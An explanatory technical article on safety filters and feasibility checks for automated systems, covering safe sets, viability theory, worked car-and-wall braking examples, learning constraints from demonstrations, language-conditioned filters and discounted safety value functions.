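# Checking that an AI system keeps a safe option when its constraints are learned or incomplete

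## Feasibility, safe sets and incomplete constraints

A feasibility check tests, before an automated system acts, whether the system will still have a safe way to continue afterwards. Obeying every rule now does not guarantee that it will. A drone flying towards a wall has hit nothing yet, but if it is going too fast to stop or turn, it will crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper that connects control engineering with generative AI, the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that seem to break no rules can still lead to states from which catastrophe is certain.

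Control engineers developed most of the theory for cases where a designer can specify exactly which outcomes are unacceptable. Often no one can, and the designer may have to learn the constraints from data, take them from an instruction in ordinary language, or work from an incomplete list. A check that the system keeps a safe option can then be wrong wherever the constraints are wrong or missing.

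### The basic terms

The state of a system is a set of variables sufficient to describe it and predict what happens next, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road. An action is whatever the system can choose at each step, such as a braking force or a sentence. For example, *Human-AI Safety* includes a hypothetical dialogue in which a chatbot should change its reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. In *The Safety Filter*, a review that puts several schools of safe control into one framework, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write a single step as x′ = f(x, u, d). Here x is the current state, u is the action, x′ is the next state, and d is a disturbance that represents everything the model leaves unspecified, including wind, a worn motor and modelling error.

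A specification is a statement, in rules, data or language, of which outcomes are unacceptable. Inside the model it becomes a failure set, the states that already violate a constraint. The safe set consists of the states from which some way of acting avoids the failure set for all future time. All remaining states form the unavoidable-failure set, which control engineers also call the backward reachable tube. It includes the failure set, and it also includes states like that of the drone, where nothing has gone wrong yet. (If the model has disturbances, "unavoidable" means that no way of acting rules failure out in the worst case.)

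Hsu and colleagues call the full safe set "maximal" to distinguish it from the smaller regions with the same property that engineers often settle for. Finding one of these smaller regions is easy. For example, a robot that stands still in a static room will never collide with anything. It is harder to find a region large enough for the robot to be useful.

The safe-action set of a state contains the actions that keep the system in the safe set, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed range. A feasibility check tests whether a proposed action belongs to the safe-action set. Checking one step ahead is enough to cover all later steps, because every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the system there. Engineers call a set with this property controlled-invariant. Recursive feasibility is the related guarantee that a system that passes the check now can pass it again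 at the next step.

In practice, the check is part of a safety filter. A task policy, the part that does the job, proposes an action. A monitor tests the proposal, and if it fails, a fallback policy takes over, such as "brake as hard as possible". Some filters substitute the nearest acceptable action instead. The fallback may never run, since the filter's purpose is to keep it available. Hsu and colleagues prove that a correctly built filter keeps the system out of the failure set under every possible task policy, provided that the monitor accepts the fallback in the system's starting state. Engineers can therefore put a filter around a task policy that they do not understand, such as a large neural network.

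### Viability theory and invariant sets

The mathematics goes back to a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. In the modern form given by Aubin (2018) in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, the theorem says that a system following a differential equation can remain in a region if and only if its velocity at every point there is tangent to the region, in a suitably general sense. This holds automatically away from the edge, so the condition only matters at the edge, where it means, roughly, that the velocity must not point outwards.

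Jean-Pierre Aubin built the field of viability theory around such questions. According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), it began in 1976 with an attempt to turn the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. "Chance" became a rule that allows several possible futures from a single state, and "necessity" the requirement that the state satisfy certain constraints at every instant. The motivating cases came from biology and economics as much as from engineering, with constraints such as scarcity or the stability of an organism's internal conditions.

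The central object of the theory is the viability kernel, the set of states within the constraints from which at least one future stays within them. The kernel is the safe set, and what Aubin and colleagues call the regulation map is the safe-action set. They illustrate the kernel with two starting points that both satisfy the constraints. Every future from the first violates the constraints in finite time, while the second has one future that stays within them and another that does not. Membership in the safe set therefore means only that a safe future exists, and the filter still has to select it.

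Control engineers express the same idea with invariant sets. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, distinguishes two kinds. A region is forward invariant if a system under a fixed policy never leaves it. It is control invariant if, at each of its states, some permitted input keeps the system inside. In robotics, the opposite case is an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles.

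These sets can have surprising shapes. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a small airplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no manoeuvre can prevent a crash once the plane is inside, the region includes every state in the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering. LaValle adds that no practical method exists for accurately deciding, in general, whether a state belongs to the region. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard exact method works on a grid of states, requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and becomes unusable beyond about six continuous variables. Most real checks therefore approximate the safe set, even when the specification is perfect.

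### A car and a wall

A car drives at 20 m/s along a straight road where it cannot swerve, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. Braking takes 4 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, so the car needs 40 m to stop. In general, a car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b).

If a wall is 60 m ahead, the car is in the safe set with 20 m to spare and can hold its speed for exactly one second. The safe-action set contains several actions while more than 40 m remain, but only full braking at 40 m. A controller that decides every tenth of a second must start braking slightly earlier, because the check applies to the state at the end of the step. The car covers 2 m per step, so a proposal to hold speed passes only while at least 42 m remain.

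If the wall is instead 30 m ahead, the car has not yet broken a rule such as "do not hit the wall". But even if it brakes fully now, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 m/s. It is therefore outside the failure set but inside the unavoidable-failure set. The difference between the two sets grows with speed. They are the same for a stationary car, but at 40 m/s the unavoidable-failure set extends 160 m in front of the wall, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

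The specification has been correct so far. Now suppose it lists only the wall at 60 m, but there is also an obstacle on the road at 30 m. The check compares the car's 40 m stopping distance with the 60 m to the wall and wrongly passes. Relying on the check also makes the collision worse. A car that brakes at once hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, while one that uses the full second the check allows starts braking only 10 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 17 m/s, with three times the energy.

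No check could have prevented that crash, because the car was already too close. If the unlisted obstacle is 50 m away instead, the error is more serious in one respect, because the car starts in the true safe set and leaves it while still passing the check. The car can stop in time if it begins braking within half a second, but the check allows a full second.

### Why omissions err in one direction

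The example is one case of a general fact. Let F be the true failure set and L the listed one, and suppose the list's only errors are omissions, so L is a subset of F. Let S(F) and S(L) be the corresponding safe sets.

1. Take any state in S(F). By definition, some policy keeps the system out of F forever from there.
2. Since L lies inside F, the same policy keeps the system out of L forever, so the state is also in S(L). Hence S(F) ⊆ S(L).

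The computed safe set contains the true one, so the computed unavoidable-failure set is too small. At any state in the true safe set, the computed safe-action set includes every safe action and possibly some unsafe ones. The same holds under disturbances, because the second line holds for each disturbance sequence. The result also follows from a proposition in Aubin's notes that the viability kernel is the largest subset of the constraints in which the system can remain.

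An omission can thus make the check too permissive but never too strict, so a designer cannot expect the errors from many small omissions to cancel out. Some omissions are harmless. An unlisted obstacle at 70 m, for example, makes no difference to the car because it is behind the wall. More computing power does not reduce the error from an omission, because even an exact calculation of S(L) includes all of it.

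The same mistake affects the fallback policy. If the car can swerve as well as brake, and a cyclist who is missing from the list is in the next lane, swerving counts as a safe continuation. The monitor then approves actions because the car could still swerve, and the filter may eventually make it do so.

None of this contradicts the theorems about safety filters. Hsu and colleagues stress that a safety guarantee means only that a system will avoid a specified class of failures under stated operating conditions, not that it is absolutely safe.

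The same two lines also point to a remedy. If a designer lists too much, so that F is a subset of L, the inclusion reverses and the check errs on the strict side. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a static building that it has no map of. The robot treats all space as forbidden until its sensors have identified it as free, and it rejects any action after which it could not brake to a stop within the known free space. Unmapped obstacles do not defeat this check, because the robot already treats unmapped space as forbidden. However, the check restricts the robot's movement, and it depends on sensors that never mark an occupied spot as free.

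Even this is not enough once other things move. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* notes that, in general, nobody can guarantee that no collision will happen in an unknown, changing environment. It therefore uses a weaker property, passive motion safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot can ensure this by itself. However, this property does little for a pedestrian who walks into the stationary robot, and it would be a poor standard for a car on a motorway.

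Forbidding whatever is unknown by default also requires a space in which "unknown" has a clear meaning. The meaning is clear for floor area, but it is much less clear what would count as unexplored for an agent that sends emails and moves money.

### Three kinds of incompleteness, and a separate problem

An incomplete specification can be incomplete through missing constraints, through learning error or through ambiguous wording. The inclusion result applies differently to each.

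**Missing constraints** are those left off the list, and they do not always concern single forbidden states. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply viability theory to software agents and point out that an agent can stay fully authorized and still become unsafe. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination amount to structuring, the crime of splitting a sum to stay under a reporting threshold. A rule that examines each transfer separately misses the pattern. If the state holds no record of earlier transfers, nobody can even express the missing constraint in terms of it. Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative evaluation of their framework to later work, but the example does not depend on it.

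**Learned constraints** have errors in both directions. A model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour may miss a real hazard and flag a harmless shadow as an obstacle. The learned failure set then neither contains the true one nor lies inside it, so the proof does not establish that either safe set contains the other. The errors can also mask each other. A false obstacle 25 m ahead would make the car brake at once, softening its collision with the undetected real one at 30 m.

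**Ambiguous wording** can make one sentence compatible with several failure sets. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, uses the example of an instruction to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. A robot may complete every washing motion and still leave the cup dirty, because the instruction gives no separate, observable criterion for cleanliness. Constraints can be ambiguous too. For example, "keep away from the stove" doesn't specify a distance. If the designer picks a narrower reading than the speaker meant, the constraint omits some failures and the check is too permissive. If the designer forbids everything that any plausible reading forbids, the check errs on the strict side, as long as the intended reading is among those considered.

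An **uncertain model** of what actions do is a different problem, although it can produce the same crash. Schoellig and colleagues note that the model of the system, the objective and the constraints may each be partly or wholly unknown, and each calls for different remedies. If the wall at 60 m is the only obstacle in the car example, the specification is complete. But if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m to stop, and a check that assumes 5 m/s² wrongly passes the car as safe. Robots face this problem constantly because, as Gao and colleagues observe, a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

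Engineers have standard ways of handling an uncertain model. In a robust formulation, they assume a range for the unknown quantity, such as a deceleration between 3 and 5 m/s², and require safety across all of it. With that range, the check rejects the 60 m case from the start. In a probabilistic formulation, they assign the unknown a distribution and require that the chance of ever failing stay below some small number δ. Hsu and colleagues warn that this second kind of assessment can miss rare, extreme events. Both formulations account only for uncertainty about how the system moves. Assuming weaker braking makes the car brake earlier for the wall, which may happen to save it from an unlisted obstacle, but does not add that obstacle to the failure set.

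A wrong braking figure is also easier to notice than a missing constraint. It shows up in ordinary driving, because the car keeps stopping later than the model predicted, and an engineer can correct the figure from records of those stops. A missing constraint may not show up in the records at all, because every prediction of position and speed can be accurate until the car crashes.

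## What a learned constraint represents

Any learned constraint will contain errors, but even a perfectly learned one could describe either of two sets of states, the failure set or the larger unavoidable-failure set. A designer who mistakes one for the other can build the wrong check even when the data are correct.

The set a learned constraint represents depends on where the constraint comes from. A designer can label failures, infer the constraint from a careful expert's behaviour, supply an image of what to avoid, or state the constraint in a sentence and have an AI model judge whether the system has violated it.

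### Labelled failures

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to learn a constraint for a robot that works from camera images. Engineers record the robot and label each image by whether it shows a failure, such as the spilled contents of a bag. They also train a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change those numbers. They then train a classifier to predict the failure labels from the numbers.

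The labels depend only on what is visible at that moment, so a perfect classifier would recover only the failure set. An image of a bag that has tipped too far to save but has not yet spilled is still labeled safe. The engineers therefore need another step to find the unavoidable-failure set, usually training a value function on the classifier's output. They also need examples of failure, which are acceptable to collect for spilled sweets but not for car crashes.

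### Inferring a constraint from safe behaviour

Demonstrations avoid this problem, because an expert's detours contain information about what the expert was avoiding. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into what they call an inverse feasibility problem. Their method assumes that the expert acts optimally, and that the learner knows how the system moves and what cost the expert is minimising, such as distance. It has four steps:

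1. Take a safe demonstration and compute its cost.
2. Sample cheaper trajectories with the same start and goal that obey all the known constraints. The expert would have preferred any of these, so each must pass through at least one forbidden state.
3. Divide the space into cells and give each cell a variable, 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted. Every cell on a demonstration must be 0, and at least one cell on each cheaper trajectory must be 1.
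4. Use an integer-programming solver to find an assignment that meets all these conditions.

Many ways of labeling cells safe or unsafe usually fit the data. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region starts with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) candidate sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations alone cut these to 256, and adding trajectories more efficient than the demonstrated ones cuts them to 3. More demonstrations would not help, because no task has a more efficient route that passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

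To find out which cells are certainly forbidden, the method marks each cell as permitted in turn and checks whether the solver can still find a solution. If it cannot, the cell must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues call the resulting set conservative because, if the grid and the sampling are fine enough, it never includes a permitted cell. However, it can omit forbidden cells, so a feasibility check that relies on it may be too permissive. These omissions can be substantial. In one experiment that penalised long movements, the method could not identify forbidden cells along long straight edges, because no lower-penalty path cuts through just one of them.

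The method also depends on the expert being optimal. If the expert overlooked a shorter route, the method wrongly marks something on that route as forbidden. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the human's. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe fell as the cost rose. The error was still the highest of all their experiments.

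### Inverse constraint learning as a game

Grids become impractical when the state has many variables. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace them with neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Their motivating example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. They treat inverse constraint learning as a game between two algorithms, one choosing a policy and the other a constraint:

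1. The constraint algorithm starts with a guess.
2. The policy algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward without violating the guessed constraint more than the expert does.
3. The constraint algorithm compares all the policies found so far with the expert, and picks the constraint that penalises them most relative to the expert.
4. The two algorithms repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose an expert always drives around a lawn. An unconstrained policy cuts across it, so the constraint algorithm forbids the lawn. If the next policy cuts through a flower bed, the flower bed becomes forbidden as well. The game settles when no better-paid behaviour remains that the expert avoided. In symbols, with J(π, f) for the total of f that policy π accumulates, the two algorithms solve

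max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where π_E is the expert's policy, r the reward, c the constraint and λ the price of violating it.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints learned over the method's rounds leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. This excess shrinks towards zero with more rounds. They do not guarantee that the learned constraint is correct everywhere, which they consider too strong a goal. Two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well. In their analysis, fully identifying the constraint would take as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs.

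That position is reasonable if a robot will use the constraint to plan its own behaviour, since it may never go near the places where the constraint is doubtful. It is harder to defend for a safety filter, which has to check whatever an arbitrary task policy proposes.

In practice, the more common error is a constraint that forbids too much. When the demonstrations cover only one task, the constraint algorithm can do well by forbidding everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues show this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the learner has to work out where the walls are. From one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the experiment's ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints also failed, but a single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

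Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, present a newer method that needs neither a known model of the system nor any unsafe data. They learn a model from the safe demonstrations, use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and count that behaviour as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulation, their method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also work from fixed datasets. The method also uses the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, which include λₜc(xₜ, uₜ) = 0 at each time t. If the expert is not right at the edge of the constraint, the multiplier λₜ must be zero, and the constraint drops out of the conditions at that moment. Demonstrations from an expert who always keeps well away from danger therefore give the learner little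 information about where the danger begins.

### Why demonstrations point to the unavoidable-failure set

The car in the earlier example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A careful driver never hits the wall and is never 30 m from it at that speed, so nobody could tell from recordings whether the driver's rule is "do not hit the wall" or "never be closer to the wall than your stopping distance".

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that this holds in general. Let F be the failure set and B(F) the unavoidable-failure set. Their Lemma 4.1 compares an expert who earns as much as possible while avoiding F with one who does the same while avoiding B(F), and concludes that the two have exactly the same optimal policies. The argument is short:

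1. A policy that always avoids F can never enter B(F), because from there it would be bound to reach F.
2. A policy that always avoids B(F) also avoids F, because F is part of B(F).
3. The two experts therefore choose from the same policies, and the same ones come out best.

The first step assumes that there are no disturbances, or that they are as bad as they can be. With milder disturbances, a driver might enter B(F) and get out again. The step also assumes that the recording continues long enough for an unavoidable crash to happen.

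The lemma doesn't depend on a particular algorithm, so it also applies to the inverse feasibility problem. If F satisfies all the conditions given to the solver, so do B(F) and every set between them, because the demonstrations avoid all these sets, and every trajectory that does better than them on the task objective passes through F and therefore through any set containing F.

Theorem 4.2 goes further and identifies which of these sets inverse constraint learning recovers under ideal conditions. Here the expert maximises reward plus entropy, a bonus for acting unpredictably, and so visits every state outside B(F) at least occasionally. In the first round of the game there is no constraint yet, so the learner visits every state, including those in B(F). The best possible classifier for telling the learner's states from the expert's is

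c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits state s. Inside B(F) the expert's frequency is zero and c is infinite. Everywhere else c is finite. The states with infinite c are therefore exactly the unavoidable-failure set, after a single round.

This depends heavily on the expert visiting every safe place. If the expert never uses a particular side street, its frequency there is also zero, and the classifier cannot distinguish the street from a hazard. Qadri and colleagues note that many tasks together cover more of the space than one. The theorem also assumes a perfect solver and a classifier that can represent any function. With ordinary data, the method recovers something closer to the unavoidable-failure set plus the places nobody went, and the network's guesses between data points make the result less precise.

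Their experiments use a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that has to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version has a control range of ±1.5 for both speed and turning rate, and a less agile one has ±0.7. They trained the constraint on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and computed the true unavoidable-failure sets separately on a grid of 8 million points. For both versions, the learned region resembled the true one, and it was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations did not cover.

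For the agile car, the unavoidable-failure set is almost the same as the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the distinction went unnoticed for so long because earlier research commonly used agile systems. The evidence comes from one simple simulated vehicle, but the lemma does not depend on it.

The learned constraint already accounts for the stopping distance of the vehicle that supplied the demonstrations, so an engineer can use it directly as a feasibility check for that vehicle without first computing which failures are unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the same connection to train a control barrier function, another way to represent a safe set.

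### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

The difficulty starts when someone reuses the constraint for a different vehicle. The car brakes at 5 m/s², so a constraint learned perfectly from its driver forbids getting closer to the wall than v²/10, or 40 m at 20 m/s. A truck that brakes half as hard needs v²/5, or 80 m at the same speed.

Suppose an engineer uses the car's constraint to check the truck. At 60 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the truck passes the check, but even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at 10 m/s. If it relies on the check and holds its speed until 40 m, the filter's fallback policy cannot prevent the crash, and the truck hits the wall at about 14 m/s. The check also loses recursive feasibility. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 40 m, the truck is 38.0 m from the wall at 19.75 m/s. The car would need 39.0 m to stop from that speed, so even the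 truck's best action fails the check.

The outcome is different if the engineer treats the car's constraint as a new failure set and computes from it which states the truck must avoid. If the truck starts braking at distance D, it has D − (400 − v²)/5 metres left when it has slowed to speed v. The car's constraint requires this to be at least v²/10, which gives D ≥ 80 − v²/10. This requirement is strictest at v = 0, where D must be at least 80 m. The computed limit therefore equals the truck's true stopping distance and adds no excess caution.

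This result holds whenever the car's unavoidable-failure set lies entirely within the truck's. A truck outside its own set can stay outside it forever, so it can also stay out of the car's set. Qadri and colleagues always recompute in this way, and they describe the transfer from a moderately agile system to a less agile one as overcautious. But they also assume that the sets are nested like this, and under that assumption the recomputed set is exactly right.

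A constraint learned from the truck's driver is safe but overcautious for the car. It requires the car to stay 80 m away when 40 m would be enough. The car can always brake as gently as a truck, so once it satisfies the constraint, it can keep satisfying it indefinitely. Recomputing does not remove the extra 40 m, because the learned set already includes it. If the car starts at 60 m, no action passes the check at first, even though the car could stop with 20 m to spare.

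Using a learned constraint directly is unsafe wherever the new system's unavoidable-failure set extends beyond the demonstrator's. If one vehicle brakes better and the other steers better, each set may include states that the other doesn't, so the learned constraint can be unsafe in some states and overcautious in others. Recomputing is safe if the learned set includes all the real failures and the engineer has a correct model of the new system. The "new system" can be the same car in different conditions, as when a constraint learned in dry weather is too permissive on the wet road from the previous section.

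Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid, to get closer to the true failure set. With a car and a truck, this gives the car's 40 m again. The result approaches the wall only if some demonstrator can stop almost instantly. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints in terms of features that do not depend on how a system moves. Chou and colleagues give a partial example, where a single demonstration on hilly ground was enough to recover the exact limit on how steep a slope the robot may cross. But that limit could still differ for a robot with better grip.

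Applying a learned constraint in new surroundings may be easier. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events. In environments not used for learning, violation rates averaged 7.8%, similar to the results with the true constraints. Temporal logic constraints can also express failures that no single moment reveals, like the series of individually normal bank transfers in the previous section.

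### An image of what to avoid

Sometimes the constraint changes after training. A robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of one corner today and a different corner tomorrow. *AnySafe* lets the user show the robot an image of the outcome to avoid, instead of training a new classifier each time.

The system compares the robot's current compressed image z with that of the user's example, z_c. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The failure set contains every state for which −sim(z, z_c) ≤ δ, so the threshold δ sets how similar an image must be to count as a failure. Before the comparison, an additional network adjusts the compressed images so that similarity reflects what matters for safety. Agrawal and colleagues train this network on labelled positions of the car or of the objects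 on the table. A picture of chocolates in a corner could mean "no chocolates on the table" or "nothing in this corner", and training on these labels makes the system use the second interpretation.

The threshold δ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of past scores into a bound on future errors. The method uses N pairs of images that the user regards as showing the same failure. It computes −sim for each pair, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes the value at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as δ. With 999 pairs and α = 0.1, this is the 900th value. If new pairs come from the same distribution, the threshold will catch at least 90% of matching failures on average.

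This guarantee covers missed failures but not false alarms, and it applies only to the failure set. The filter compares δ with a learned value function, which estimates how closely the future will resemble the forbidden image even if the robot does its best to avoid it. Agrawal and colleagues assume this estimate's errors are small but do not calibrate it, which in the car example would mean calibrating the wall's position but not the stopping distance.

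The system was tested in simulation on a car with 50 different constraint images. Its filter's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states, was 94%, compared with 97% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. Without the additional network, the system's balanced accuracy was 76%. The fallback policy was also run from 250 starting states where a safe continuation existed. It failed in 8% of them, about the same as the fixed filter's 9%. Calibration controlled the size of the failure set. For desired radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

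Agrawal and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table under a person's remote control. Across 30 recorded sweeps with different constraint images, the objects came closer to the forbidden region than the threshold allowed less than 2% of the time. The system also detected a forbidden region that all the fixed filters missed, which lay between two regions those filters had learned. But it can adapt only to images like those in the world model's training data, which excludes images of new kinds of accident. Recognising such cases requires a measure of the model's uncertainty.

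### A sentence and a vision-language model

Most people find it easiest to state a constraint in words. The simplest way to apply it is to add those words to the robot's instructions, but this can fail completely. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) told a robot policy called π0.5 not to hit or grasp any object. It still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

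They therefore tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could judge failures for a separate filter. They generated 5,000 simulated trajectories of a robot arm at a table, 88.6% of which contained a violation. From these they sampled 500 single moments, half of them failures, and showed each to eleven models along with a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". Failures included touching the bottle, pushing another object into it, and having already knocked it over.

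The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8% of the moments correctly. It was right on 95.2% of the harmless ones but only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 was similar, with 91.2% and 52.8%. Two models detected no failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of failures but also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless moments.

Most of these models err in the dangerous direction for a feasibility check, because every failure they miss is left out of the failure set. Showing them more of the action did not help, and with short sequences of ten frames the best model caught only 37.6% of failures. Part of the problem is basic perception, since only one of the eleven models named the object closest to the gripper more than 53% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but overall accuracy would be the wrong way to judge them. A model that always answers "no failure" scores 50% on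 this balanced test, and would score far higher in normal operation, where failures are rare.

Because of these results, Tabbara and colleagues did not use the models' judgements to train their filter. They used a margin function, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. In this case it was the distance between the arm and the nearest forbidden object, minus a small threshold, and the simulator supplied the exact distance. What the filter takes from language is only which object to avoid. One version of it received exact object positions and a code for the constraint, and another received camera images and the sentence. They tested both in 50 scenes per task, with a controller that ignores the constraint:

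| | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with images and a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: episodes with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: episodes with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduces collisions, but not nearly enough to rely on, and it almost entirely prevents the robot from doing the wiping task. The version with exact positions also collides in almost half of the episodes, so language and vision are not the only causes. A common problem is that the arm hits one forbidden object while avoiding another close to it. The method is also too slow for a real robot, which needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. Choosing a safe action takes about 220 milliseconds, and the simulation waits until the filter finishes.

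To find out whether the filter follows the sentence or just avoids everything, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards an object that the constraint named, and then towards one that it did not. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%, so the sentence made a difference. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, and most of the difference disappeared. In the wiping task, the figures were 38% and 56% with objects seen in training, and 56% and 70% with unseen ones.

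Results were better in a third task, where the robot had to stack coloured blocks in a given order. With three blocks, the filter kept to the order in 80% of episodes with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, it did so in 64% with familiar colours and 44% with new ones. These results are weaker evidence about safety because the task's margin function counts every state in which the gripper is not above the correct block as a failure, so the filter guides the arm towards a target rather than away from a hazard.

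In the stacking task, Tabbara and colleagues also made the instruction ambiguous by replacing two of the cubes with cylinders while still telling the robot to grasp a cube of a given colour. In 64% of episodes, the filter guided the robot to the cylinders of the named colours in the right order. They point out that whether the filter should have done so or refused to act depends on what the user meant.

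## Estimating from data whether failure can still be avoided

Once a designer has a failure set, they still have to work out from which states failure has become unavoidable. A computer can calculate this exactly for a system with a few variables. A robot that works from camera images may need hundreds of variables, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the safety value function, which indicates whether failure can still be avoided from a given state.

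### The safety value function

The calculation starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative inside the failure set. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will meet from state s onwards if it acts as safely as it can. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The worst moment from s onwards is either now or later, and the system can choose the action that makes the later part as good as possible. If V(s) is negative, every way of acting leads to failure, so the states with negative values form the unavoidable-failure set.

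For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², we can define the margin as the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. V is then the margin left when the car has braked fully to a stop. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, V is 20 m when the wall is 60 m away and −10 m when the wall is 30 m away.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards over time. A sum would be wrong here because good moments could offset a crash. A drive with margins of 10, 10 and −1 totals 19, while one with margins of 3, 3 and 3 totals 9, even though only the first crashes. Comparing the minimums, −1 and 3, ranks the drives correctly.

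A system with four states shows how the equation works, and how an error in it spreads:

| State | Leads to | Margin | Correct value | Value if C's margin is misread as +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or D | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | C | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | C | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| D | D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

B violates no constraint, but it leads only to C, so V(B) = min{1, −1} = −1. From A the system can go to D instead, so V(A) = min{3, max(−1, 2)} = 2. A filter therefore allows the move from A to D and rejects the move from A to B.

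Suppose the failure classifier wrongly gives C a margin of +0.5. V(B) becomes min{1, 0.5} = 0.5, so the filter allows the move to B, after which the system cannot avoid C. The classifier was right about B, but its error at C spreads back to the value of every state from which the system cannot avoid C. V(A) is still 2, so checking the value at A does not reveal the error.

False alarms can be dangerous too. Suppose the classifier is right about C but gives D a margin of −2. Then both moves from A fail the check, and the fallback policy picks the action with the highest value. That is the move to B (−1) rather than D (−2), and it leads to the real failure.

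### Why training needs a discount

The Bellman equation alone does not determine V. For D, which leads only back to itself, the equation is V(D) = min{2, V(D)}, and every number up to 2 satisfies it. The correct value is the largest solution, 2, but a learning algorithm that starts from a guess of −5 would stay at −5.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discounted form:

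V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a guess of −5 for D becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.3, and further updates bring it towards 2. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, because each repetition brings any two guesses closer together and only one solution can remain. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, γ can be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The solution approaches the original safety value as γ approaches 1, so engineers often raise γ during training.

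Discounting makes distant failures look milder. Suppose a system has a margin of 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure k steps later, when the margin is −1. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive when the failure is seven or more steps away, so a filter that checks only the sign would classify a state where failure is unavoidable as safe. With γ = 0.99, this happens when the failure is 69 or more steps away. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) proves a general bound of this form, in which the weight of a failure is multiplied by γ for each step of delay.

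This is one reason to require a value above a positive threshold ε instead of just above zero. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place. Its numerical results closely match exact solutions.

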